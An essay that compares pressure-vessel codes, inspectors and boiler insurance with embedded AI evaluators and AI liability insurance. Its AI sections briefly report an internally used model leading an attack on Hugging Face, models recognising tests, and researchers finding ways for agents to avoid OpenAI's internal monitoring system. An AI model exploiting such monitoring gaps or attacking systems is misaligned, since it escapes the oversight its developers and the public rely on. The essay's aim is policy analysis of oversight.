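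The EU could also have postponed less. A few of the Act's high-risk rules are precise enough to enforce without any standard. For example, providers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, and when software identifies a person by their face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The 2026 regulation postponed these rules, along with the vague ones, until at least December 2027.

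## How equipment and makers are checked

When a law requires equipment to meet a code, someone still has to check that each vessel or elevator complies. Engineers call this work conformity assessment, which covers testing, certification and inspection. For a pressure vessel, it starts before the maker cuts any steel and continues until the owner scraps the vessel, perhaps forty years later.

### From order to stamp

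Suppose a factory in Ohio orders the 200 psi vessel in the earlier thickness example to use as a compressed-air tank, with fully X-rayed welds and an allowance for corrosion. Ohio, like most states, requires such a tank to carry the ASME stamp, so the factory must buy it from a maker that holds an ASME Certificate of Authorization.

To get the certificate, the maker writes a quality control manual. It covers who orders the steel, who checks the drawings, how the shop tests its welders and what happens to a part that fails a check. The maker also signs a contract with an authorized inspection agency, usually an insurance company or a jurisdiction. A review team then visits the shop and watches the staff follow the manual on a real or demonstration vessel. The certificate lasts three years, after which the maker needs another review.

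In a handbook for its volunteers, ASME (2012) distinguishes accreditation from product certification, two terms that people often confuse. Accreditation means ASME has accepted an organisation, such as an inspection agency, as competent to assess others. Product certification means ASME has accepted a supplier as capable of making things that meet the standard. Neither shows that a particular tank is sound. The supplier remains responsible for that, and the authorized inspector checks each tank.

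The maker's engineer designs the tank and calculates its wall thickness. In Canada, provincial engineers review and register the design before construction starts. Most American states have no such step, and the inspector has to verify only that the required calculations exist. The maker is responsible for their accuracy, so an arithmetic mistake could get past the inspector.

Before work begins, the inspector goes through the shop's checklist for the tank and marks the hold points, which are steps where the shop must stop until the inspector has looked. Hold points are useful because much of the evidence about how the maker built a tank is hard to see once the tank is finished. One might come when the plates arrive, so the inspector can match the numbers on the steel to the mill's test certificate. Another might come just before the shop welds the last end on, because the inside of the seams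 is much harder to see afterwards. The inspector also reviews the X-rays and watches the pressure test, which is done at 260 psi for this tank.

If everything is in order, the maker stamps the nameplate with the ASME mark and fills in a data report listing the steel, the thicknesses, the joint efficiency and the test pressure. The maker and the inspector sign the report. It includes a disclaimer of any warranty by the inspector or the inspector's employer, so the inspector's signature certifies only that the tank complies with the code. An inspector who finds a fault can refuse to sign, and the maker then can't stamp the tank or sell it for use in most states.

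A maker can inspect its own small vessels, up to five cubic feet at 250 psi or one and a half cubic feet at 600 psi, as long as the inspection agency reviews the shop every year. The permitted size falls as the pressure rises because size and pressure both add to the energy a vessel can release.

### The National Board

The boiler code of 1915 offered every state the same construction rules, but each state still qualified its own inspectors in its own way. An official in Pennsylvania couldn't easily tell whether an inspector in Ohio was competent, so a boiler that had passed in one state could need another inspection and stamp in the next. As a result, manufacturers still couldn't rely on selling the same boiler everywhere.

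On December 2, 1919, Ohio's chief inspector, Carl Myers, met chief inspectors from other jurisdictions to discuss a joint board. The meeting led to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the chief inspectors of states, provinces and cities. The board sets an examination for inspectors and gives a commission to those who pass and have enough experience. A state that trusts the examination can accept a tank that a commissioned inspector checked in another state.

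The National Board also registers vessels. The maker sends it the data report and stamps a National Board number on the vessel, and most US jurisdictions require this. Registration began in 1921, and the board had more than 45 million data reports by about 2011. An inspector who finds an old vessel with no drawings can look up what it is made of and how thick the wall was when new.

### Forty years of service

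Once the tank is in place, an inspector checks the installation, including whether the relief valve can let out enough air. The state then issues an operating certificate with an expiry date. Inspection intervals differ by state and type of equipment. Large steam boilers usually need an internal inspection every year, while an air tank may go two or three years between inspections.

The data report makes later inspections much more informative. The example tank's wall was 0.37 inches thick when new and needs to be at least 0.24 inches thick to hold its pressure. If an inspector measures 0.32 inches after ten years, the wall has lost 0.05 inches, or 0.005 a year. It has 0.08 inches to spare, so it should last another 16 years at that rate. The National Board's inspection code limits the gap before the next internal inspection to half the remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter. Here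 the limit is eight years, though a state can demand an earlier inspection. Halving the remaining life leaves a margin in case the tank rusts faster than it has so far.

The same code distinguishes repairing a tank from altering it. A repair restores the tank to a safe condition, while an alteration changes something described in the original data report that affects the tank's ability to hold pressure. Raising the permitted pressure from 200 to 250 psi is an alteration even if nobody touches the metal, because the old calculations no longer apply. Either job normally requires an inspector's acceptance, a new report to go with the original, and a repair firm with its own National Board certificate.

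A repair that misses part of the damage can be fatal. In 2012 a contractor repaired the corroded bottom of a steam-system tank at the Loy-Lange Box Company in St. Louis. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2022 investigation report, the contractor replaced the middle of the bottom plate but left a ring of thinned original metal around it. Nobody made the company replace the ring, and it failed on April 3, 2017. The tank flew out of the building and crashed through the roof of a neighbouring business. Four people died, three of them at the neighbouring business.

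### Elevators

An elevator arrives at the building in pieces, so most of the checking happens there. The installer submits plans to the jurisdiction and gets a permit. When the elevator is ready, the installer's mechanics run an acceptance test while an inspector watches. They overload the car to see whether the brake holds, and trip the governor to see whether the safeties stop a full car. A certificate under A17.7, the code for unusual designs, doesn't replace this test, since a sound design can still be badly installed.

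The owner then has to repeat the tests. Every year, mechanics test the safeties with an empty car at low speed. Every five years, they test them with a full load at the rated speed, which is a better test but harder on the equipment. In New York City, a company independent of the one doing the annual test has to witness it. ASME accredits the organisations that certify elevator inspectors rather than examining the inspectors itself, so the system has one more layer than the National Board's.

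In 2018, the Auditor General of Ontario examined the work of the Technical Standards and Safety Authority, the non-profit body that inspects the province's elevators. The auditor found that more than 80 per cent of them had failed their inspection in the most recent year, and that the problem had grown worse in each of the previous five years. A few large companies did most of the maintenance, and the authority had struggled to make them do the work the law required.

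Inspectors may fail an elevator for overdue maintenance, so a failed inspection doesn't mean that the car is about to fall. A strict inspector will also fail more elevators than a careless one. But when four elevators in five fail and nearly all of them keep running, owners and maintenance companies learn that failing has few consequences. Ontario's inspectors were finding faults but lacked a quick penalty to get them fixed.

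In Philadelphia in 1918, by contrast, the problem was that the city inspector seemed to have missed some buildings altogether. Expiry dates on certificates help with this because an auditor can count the expired ones and work out how far behind the inspectors are.

### Evaluators move into the AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model when it was nearly ready for release, as if a boiler inspector saw only the pressure test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, considers late testing inadequate because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it, much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures,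 and a model may recognise a test. The same argument justifies hold points.

METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the break-in, had already tried a wider kind of check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the danger from agents that the companies were using themselves, which is closer to a periodic factory inspection than to product approval.

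METR's review of October 20, 2026 was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a document that Anthropic had written, like an inspector who checks a maker's calculations without visiting the shop. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review but did neither.

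METR has since had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside big banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still remove information in specified categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

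The first results came on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

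Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the cuts. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is a real danger, but preventing it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision. The committee could have read the evidence in confidence, so the refusal went further than the stated reason required.

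### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations with quite different tasks: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so when used inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality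 of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides whether to grant each further request, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though such a model led the attack on Hugging Face. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects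 to deepen these relationships.

The rule on conversations is the most worrying. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which say that Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A company has good reason to stop rumours from appearing as findings. But an employee's statement may be the only evidence that a monitor is often switched off, and OpenAI would then decide whether the public heard about it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

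A smaller exercise at OpenAI shows what this kind of access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid the system, and that it did not cover any reinforcement learning runs when they started. An outside tester with only the finished model would have been very unlikely to find that gap. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models.

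### Five differences from an authorized inspector

The table compares these arrangements, and the external auditors promised under the White House accord, with a boiler inspector:

| | Authorized inspector | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The maker pays the inspection agency | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies computing | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing | Presumably the AI company |
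| Who qualifies them | The National Board, by examination | Anthropic, by its own criteria | OpenAI, which must approve Transluce's staff | No common qualification |
| What standard they apply | The boiler code | Anthropic's claims and thresholds | Questions agreed with OpenAI | Internal standards due by January 31 |
| Who can refuse approval | The inspector | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI and its parent foundation | No outsider, on the terms announced |
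| What is published | A signed data report, usually registered | Findings, with cuts | Findings, with cuts and limits on internal models | Not settled |

METR is financially more independent than the boiler inspector. It accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and is funded by individuals, charities and governments. But METR needs the company's permission for access. A boilermaker that loses its inspection agency has to tell ASME and find another one or stop stamping vessels, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and go on releasing models.

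An AI company's power to choose its own assessors is a bigger weakness. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, own no Anthropic shares and not depend on the company financially or operationally. Those conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Besides METR, it uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits when customers trust Claude. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is probably better described as a skilled contractor. A shared list of disqualifying interests would not be hard to write, although an examination like the National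 Board's would be in a field this young.

The lack of a standard is the most important problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's safety claims. This could start at once and gives evaluators something definite to test. But the developer chooses the claims, and could choose true ones that don't establish safety. The maker of the Brockton boiler, for example, could have truthfully claimed that the boiler had passed its pressure test.

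A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated AI research between one risk report and the next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could only publish its doubt, whereas a boiler inspector who thought a wall might be too thin would measure it and refuse to sign until the answer was clear.

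If an evaluator could refuse to approve a whole model, the decision would depend on a few people's judgment about a risk that nobody can measure well, and a developer could fairly call it arbitrary. An evaluator could instead hold up individual steps that depend on a yes-or-no check. For example, a company could agree not to start a large reinforcement learning run until an outsider had confirmed that the monitoring system was on and covered the run. This would be a hold point in the boilermaker's sense. The check would not require a theory of how models fail, and it would have exposed the gap that the two researchers found at OpenAI.

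OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce could partly serve this purpose. The uncut report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. The committee will therefore see all the evidence, although it belongs to the organisation under inspection.

AI evaluators do more than boiler inspectors only in publishing written reports. An inspector's signature is enough because anyone can look up the code it refers to. When an evaluator relies on judgment instead of a code, readers need the evidence to check the conclusion, so large cuts to a published report do more damage in AI than they would in boiler inspection. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. AEF-1 therefore resembles the rules for inspection agencies more than the formula for boiler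 wall thickness.

Staffing may be less of an obstacle than it looks. METR's first study at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. At that size, four studies a year at each of the six companies would need around 14 people working full time. Finding 14 people with the right skills and no ties to the industry is difficult but possible. They would still fall behind if every new model needed its own study, and METR's study answered only one question.

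### When a model changes

An embedded evaluator's findings, like an operating certificate, describe the system as it was on the day of the check. Tanks change slowly as they rust, and the law requires their owners to report any larger change. AI companies change their models all the time, and no rule yet specifies which changes require a new check.

The National Board distinguishes repairs from alterations. Giving a model new tools should count as an alteration, even if the change looks minor because nobody has retrained the model. It is like raising the pressure rating on a boiler's nameplate. When an agent that could only draft emails becomes able to send them, its mistakes can have greater consequences, and a test of the old arrangement doesn't cover them.

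Retraining is harder to classify. A developer who trains a model to stop giving dangerous advice intends a repair. But training can change how the model behaves on subjects unrelated to the fault, while patching a tank affects the metal near the patch. The safest rule would treat all retraining as an alteration and require the main tests to be repeated. That would be expensive for a company that makes small corrections every week, and the company might leave faults in place to avoid the expense. A short fixed set of tests for small corrections, with a full assessment at set intervals, would reduce both problems.

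The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is convenient for deciding who must do the paperwork, but people have stripped the safeguards from downloadable models with a tiny fraction of that compute. A large change can also leave the danger in place, as when the St. Louis contractor replaced most of a plate but not the dangerous part. The boiler rule depends instead on whether a change affects the vessel's ability to hold pressure.

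To apply any such rule, an inspector would need to know what the model was like before. For a tank, this information is in the data report. A similar report for an AI model could list the exact version, the tools it may use, the safeguards around it and its test results, and both the developer and the evaluator could sign it. If parts were sensitive, the developer could file it confidentially with a registry. Without that record, an evaluator who returns after six months can't easily tell whether the model in use is still the one that passed.

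## What insurers add

Many boiler inspectors work for an insurance company that has to pay if the boiler explodes, so the company has a financial reason to inspect well. This arrangement is about fifty years older than the boiler code and grew out of a Manchester association that opposed insurance. If METR wrongly judges an AI model to be safe, it may lose some of its reputation, but it won't have to pay for the damage.

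### Manchester and Hartford

Boiler explosions killed at least 486 people in Britain in the 1850s, more than twice as many as in the 1840s. Parliament had regulated boilers on passenger ships and trains but not in factories. In January 1855, the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which employed inspectors to examine its members' boilers. Fairbairn also hoped to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

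Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspector wrote a report, and the member decided what to do about it. If an inspected boiler exploded, the association paid nothing. Its committee rejected insurance, expecting insured owners to become careless. But many owners wanted cover, and from 1859 new companies sold them insurance and inspection together. The association lost so much business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

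The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, combined inspection with insurance from the start. The company, now called HSB, says the insurance gave owners a reason to accept an inspection and guaranteed its quality. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report for February 1869, when its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. One inspector knocked a hole in a corroded plate by tapping it with a hammer. The inspectors condemned four boilers, and the company insured the others only after their owners had put them in good repair. According to the report, the only test that state and city inspectors had to apply was a water-pressure test, which could miss corrosion.

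The insurer's main sanction was to withdraw cover, which worked only if the owner needed it. In 1870 the chairman of a British boiler insurer told a parliamentary committee that his company could refuse to renew a policy but could not condemn a boiler. He knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Other customers would not stop production for an internal examination, so the insurer had to drop them or inspect only the outside. Of at least 100,000 boilers in Britain, fewer than 20,000 were independently inspected, and their owners were probably the more careful ones.

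### What an inspection is worth to the insurer

Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's actuarial paper *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916). Fitch warned that an insurer that made large cuts to this spending would risk a proportionally larger rise in claims.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an explosion does $50,000 of harm, and the policy pays the first $5,000. The insurer can skip inspections, pay for an ordinary one or pay for a thorough one:

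| Per boiler, per year | No inspection | Ordinary | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of explosion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of inspection | $0 | $20 | $40 |
| Expected claims | $50 | $10 | $5 |
| **Insurer's total cost** | **$50** | **$30** | **$45** |
| Expected harm to everyone | $500 | $100 | $50 |
| **Total cost to everyone** | **$500** | **$120** | **$90** |

The insurer chooses the ordinary inspection, which is much better for everyone than no inspection. A thorough inspection would prevent another $50 of harm for $20, but the insurer would save only $5 of that, so it has no reason to pay for one. If the policy paid only $500, expected claims without any inspection would be $5, and the insurer would not inspect. This happened in Britain, where owners often bought nominal policies of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and insurers sometimes didn't send anyone.

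In practice, the gap between the policy limit and the harm could be even larger. Fitch reports that the usual limit had until recently been about $5,000 per boiler, and puts the property loss at Brockton at about $250,000, not counting the 58 deaths.

The insurer's incentive also depends on liability law, because the insurer doesn't pay for harm to others unless its customer is liable for it. For much of the nineteenth century, injured British workers could rarely win damages from their employers. A boilermaker told the parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". By Fitch's time, American policies covered deaths and injuries, and new workers' compensation laws were leading owners to buy higher limits. Those laws gave insurers a stronger reason to protect people as well as machinery.

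Incentives can't help an inspector find an undetectable crack, as Brockton showed. But an insurer that pays for the damage such cracks cause has a reason to want better boilers, and the company's "Hartford Standards" for design and maintenance were in use long before ASME wrote its code.

### The insurer as official inspector

States now do much of the compelling that early insurers could not. Hartford Steam Boiler's *Form 10-K/A* (1997), its annual report for 1996, explains that states normally accept its inspections when they issue operating certificates, and that owners can't legally run many types of equipment without one, so a single visit can satisfy both the insurer and the state. The company also called itself the world's largest authorized inspection agency for ASME codes. Its competitors in this work include another insurer, Factory Mutual, which is listed in ASME's *Organizations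 Holding Authorized Inspection Agency Certificates of Accreditation* (2025).

This double role creates a conflict of interest. An insurer that fails a customer's boiler may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor. But if it passes a bad boiler, it may have to pay a claim far larger than the premium. An agency that inspects a new vessel for the manufacturer for a fee, and never insures it, doesn't face that risk, so accreditation has to do more to keep its inspections strict.

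Insurers can still do careless work even though they pay for losses. In 1901 a British government report found that neglect by an insurer's inspector had contributed to a boiler explosion at an electricity works in Sydenham, according to Grace's Guide's *Engine, Boiler and Employers' Liability Insurance Co*. Insurers also help write the code, and their staff can misuse that role, as an insurer's employee did in *Hydrolevel*.

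### AI cover in 2026

For several years, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers are also narrowing cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies separately, so a company could hold all of them and still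 have AI losses that none of them cover.

Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) sells cover for part of this gap. In March 2026, it announced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses, which partner insurers would add to their own policies once regulators approved it (HSB, 2026). The insurance covers the same three kinds of harm that the broadest exclusion removes. For example, it might pay if a shop's AI cleaning robot hits a customer, or if a retailer's employee uses a chatbot to write dishwasher installation instructions and the dishwasher floods a kitchen.

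Neither the announcement nor HSB's product page mentions an inspection or audit as a condition. By contrast, HSB once refused to insure a boiler until the owner had repaired it. The likely reason for the change is cost, since a small shop's premium would not pay for an audit, just as a £100 boiler policy did not always pay for a visit. The shop also can't give an inspector access to the model's internals, so the inspector could check only how the shop uses it. This kind of insurance compensates victims but puts little pressure on the model's developer.

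At least one policy depends on an audit against a published standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Under the plan Fortune (2025) describes, independent auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of insurance depends on how well the agent does. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy through AIUC-1 certification, according to LRQA, a firm that offers services related to the standard. Certified companies must also put their agents through thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers.

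AIUC comes closest to the Hartford model, but it combines jobs that the boiler system separates. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write the reports. AIUC's founders defend this arrangement by arguing that it would lose money if certified agents caused many claims. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, because traditional insurers back its policies. A consensus committee could take over the standard so that AIUC could not relax a requirement by itself.

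Harbor, a San Francisco startup, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The plan is attractive because Harbor would pay when its monitoring and blocking fail, but it had just raised only $10 million, and one large claim could use that up.

The market for AI liability insurance is still small. *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (Agent Insured, 2026) counted at least twelve sellers of substantial cover in April, with limits such as $9.25 million and $25 million per customer. The guide is unsigned, so it is only a rough indication. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026).

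### Too few losses to set a price

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Companies that merely use AI barely appear in the study, though they are the customers HSB wants to insure.

Fitch writes that the founders of Hartford Steam Boiler had only the "meager experience" of a few English companies and relied largely on judgment. They charged between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, so a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. Low limits kept their mistakes affordable. The company could also learn about the risk without waiting for explosions, because inspectors kept finding defects. In 1915 alone it recorded almost 179,000 defects, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

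AI insurers could likewise start with low limits and count test failures as well as claims. But nobody yet knows how well a model's failure in a simulated attack predicts a claim, whereas engineers know how a corroded plate leads to an explosion. Models also change so fast that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

Insurers would need to test for the right faults, too. Hinton's article cites Kenneally's figure that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if it is even roughly right, an insurer that reuses its cyber checklist will miss most of the danger, just as the state inspectors missed corrosion when they used their water test.

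### One model, many claims

Insurance works best when customers have their accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. Their insurer should expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent, it would get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the $1 billion year will probably bankrupt the insurer.

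Boilers can fail together, but usually only in one place. Thirty-six exploded at the same time in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. A faulty AI model could affect customers all over the world on the same day. Lyons gives a smaller example, in which a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

An insurer can reduce this danger by limiting how many of its customers rely on any one model and buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Both are harder when a few developers supply most of the market. Lyons points out that insurers faced a similar problem with hacking twenty years ago, excluded it from ordinary policies and then built a large market in separate cyber cover. Insurers may do the same with AI, but the cyber market is weak evidence that they could survive a failure affecting most of their customers at once.

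### Losses larger than any insurer

Pooling raises the amount insurers can pay. Industrial Risk Insurers, a pool in which Hartford Steam Boiler held a 23.5 per cent share at the end of 1996, covered large factories that had invested in sprinklers and other protection. A pool for AI could similarly cover only developers that met a safety standard.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) draws on a larger model, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Today each large plant carries about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors must contribute, for a total of about $16 billion. This gives the owners a reason to care about one another's safety. There are more than 90 such reactors, but only six companies in the White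 House accord on AI, and each would have to promise about $2.7 billion to reach the same total.

Kierans and colleagues expect developers to resist compulsory certification, so they suggest offering the liability cap to those that accept it. This could win the industry's support, but it has the same weakness as the $5,000 boiler policy, because neither the developer nor its insurer saves money by preventing harm beyond the cap. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap on liability does not limit the risk itself.

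A government can also act as insurer of last resort. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress brought them back by promising to share very large losses. A free guarantee for AI would weaken the incentive to be careful, so a government should charge for it and withhold it from developers that fail an audit. No fund could compensate the victims of the worst outcomes people fear from AI, and the prospect of a claim for such harm adds little to a developer's reasons for caution. Preventing those outcomes requires rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as hold points during training.

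Compulsory insurance would at least reach the developers and users who would never buy cover voluntarily. In the 1880s, British trade unions backed bills for compulsory inspection, certification or insurance of boilers, but the bills all failed, largely because private inspection and insurance bodies opposed them. A law for AI would need to set a high minimum for cover, or companies would buy the modern equivalent of a £100 policy. It would also need to require an audit, since HSB's product suggests that insurers won't always demand one. If no insurer would offer the required cover for the most powerful models, the law would effectively ban them, and a legislature should make that decision openly.

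## Whether the codes made equipment safer

Committees, inspectors and insurers all cost money, so copying them for AI makes sense only if they prevented accidents. Deaths fell a long way, and the codes usually get the credit. *Pressure vessel safety*, the Oak Ridge history, credits codes and standards for the reliable service of modern vessels. But steel and boiler design were improving over much of the same period, so the fall in deaths alone doesn't show that the codes caused it.

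### What the counts show

In 1880 the Hartford company recorded 170 boiler explosions in the United States, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions. *Steam*, a handbook of the time, gives 198 explosions for 1887, describes both years as typical of the decade, and adds that many explosions no doubt went unrecorded.

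More than a century later, boiler and pressure vessel accidents killed 127 people in North America from 1992 to 2001, about 13 a year (ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*). The United States had about 50 million people in 1880, and the United States and Canada had about 300 million in the 1990s, so deaths per head fell by about 99 per cent. The fall for boilers alone was larger, because half of the later deaths involved unfired pressure vessels, such as air tanks.

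Britain has better data for the years in between. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report every explosion within 24 hours, and Moggridge's *Report to Board of Trade* gives yearly totals up to 1914. The first row below comes from Bartrip.

| Britain, yearly average | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 | 147 |
| 1882–92 | 59 | 29 | 49 |
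| 1892–1902 | 80 | 30 | 37 |
| 1902–14 | 78 | 21 | 27 |

Wider reporting probably explains most of the rise in explosions. The 1882 Act counted steam pipes, valves and cooking pans as boilers, and the Irish Statute Book's *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* shows that Parliament later added British ships. The weather also affected the totals. Hot-water heating systems in churches and similar buildings had 27 explosions in 1894–95 and none the next year. Since the later figures cover more kinds of equipment, the true fall in deaths was probably larger than the table suggests.

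Calculating an explosion rate also requires the number of boilers, which nobody knew exactly. In June 1895 the minister responsible, James Bryce, assumed that Britain had 150,000 to 200,000 and told Parliament that about one in 2,000 exploded each year, the same rate as in 1871 (Hansard). That implies 75 to 100 explosions a year, which roughly matches the official total for every kind of vessel, so Bryce seems to have included pipes and pans in his count of explosions but divided by the number of steam boilers.

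Alfred Emmott, an MP and a director of a boiler insurance company, used a more consistent count in a 1900 debate (Hansard). He put explosions of steam-generating boilers alone at 56 a year in 1866–75 and 28 a year in 1888–97. With 150,000 boilers in use, the later figure means that about one in 5,300 exploded each year. By this measure the risk had fallen by more than half, while the minister's figures showed no progress.

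### What else was changing

British deaths from boiler explosions began to fall around 1870, before Parliament required explosions to be reported. At the time, inspectors saw fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers. Bartrip lists several other possible causes. Mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, came into use from 1865. Makers began to drill rivet holes and rivet by machine in the 1870s. Better medical care saved some of the injured, and an 1880 law made employers liable for more accidents.

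In 1900 the British state did not inspect railway locomotive boilers, and the railway companies relied on their own engineers. Yet Hewison's *Locomotive Boiler Explosions* (1983) lists only 15 explosions in the twentieth century, down from 122 in the nineteenth. Small sawmills, however, lacked the railways' size and skilled staff.

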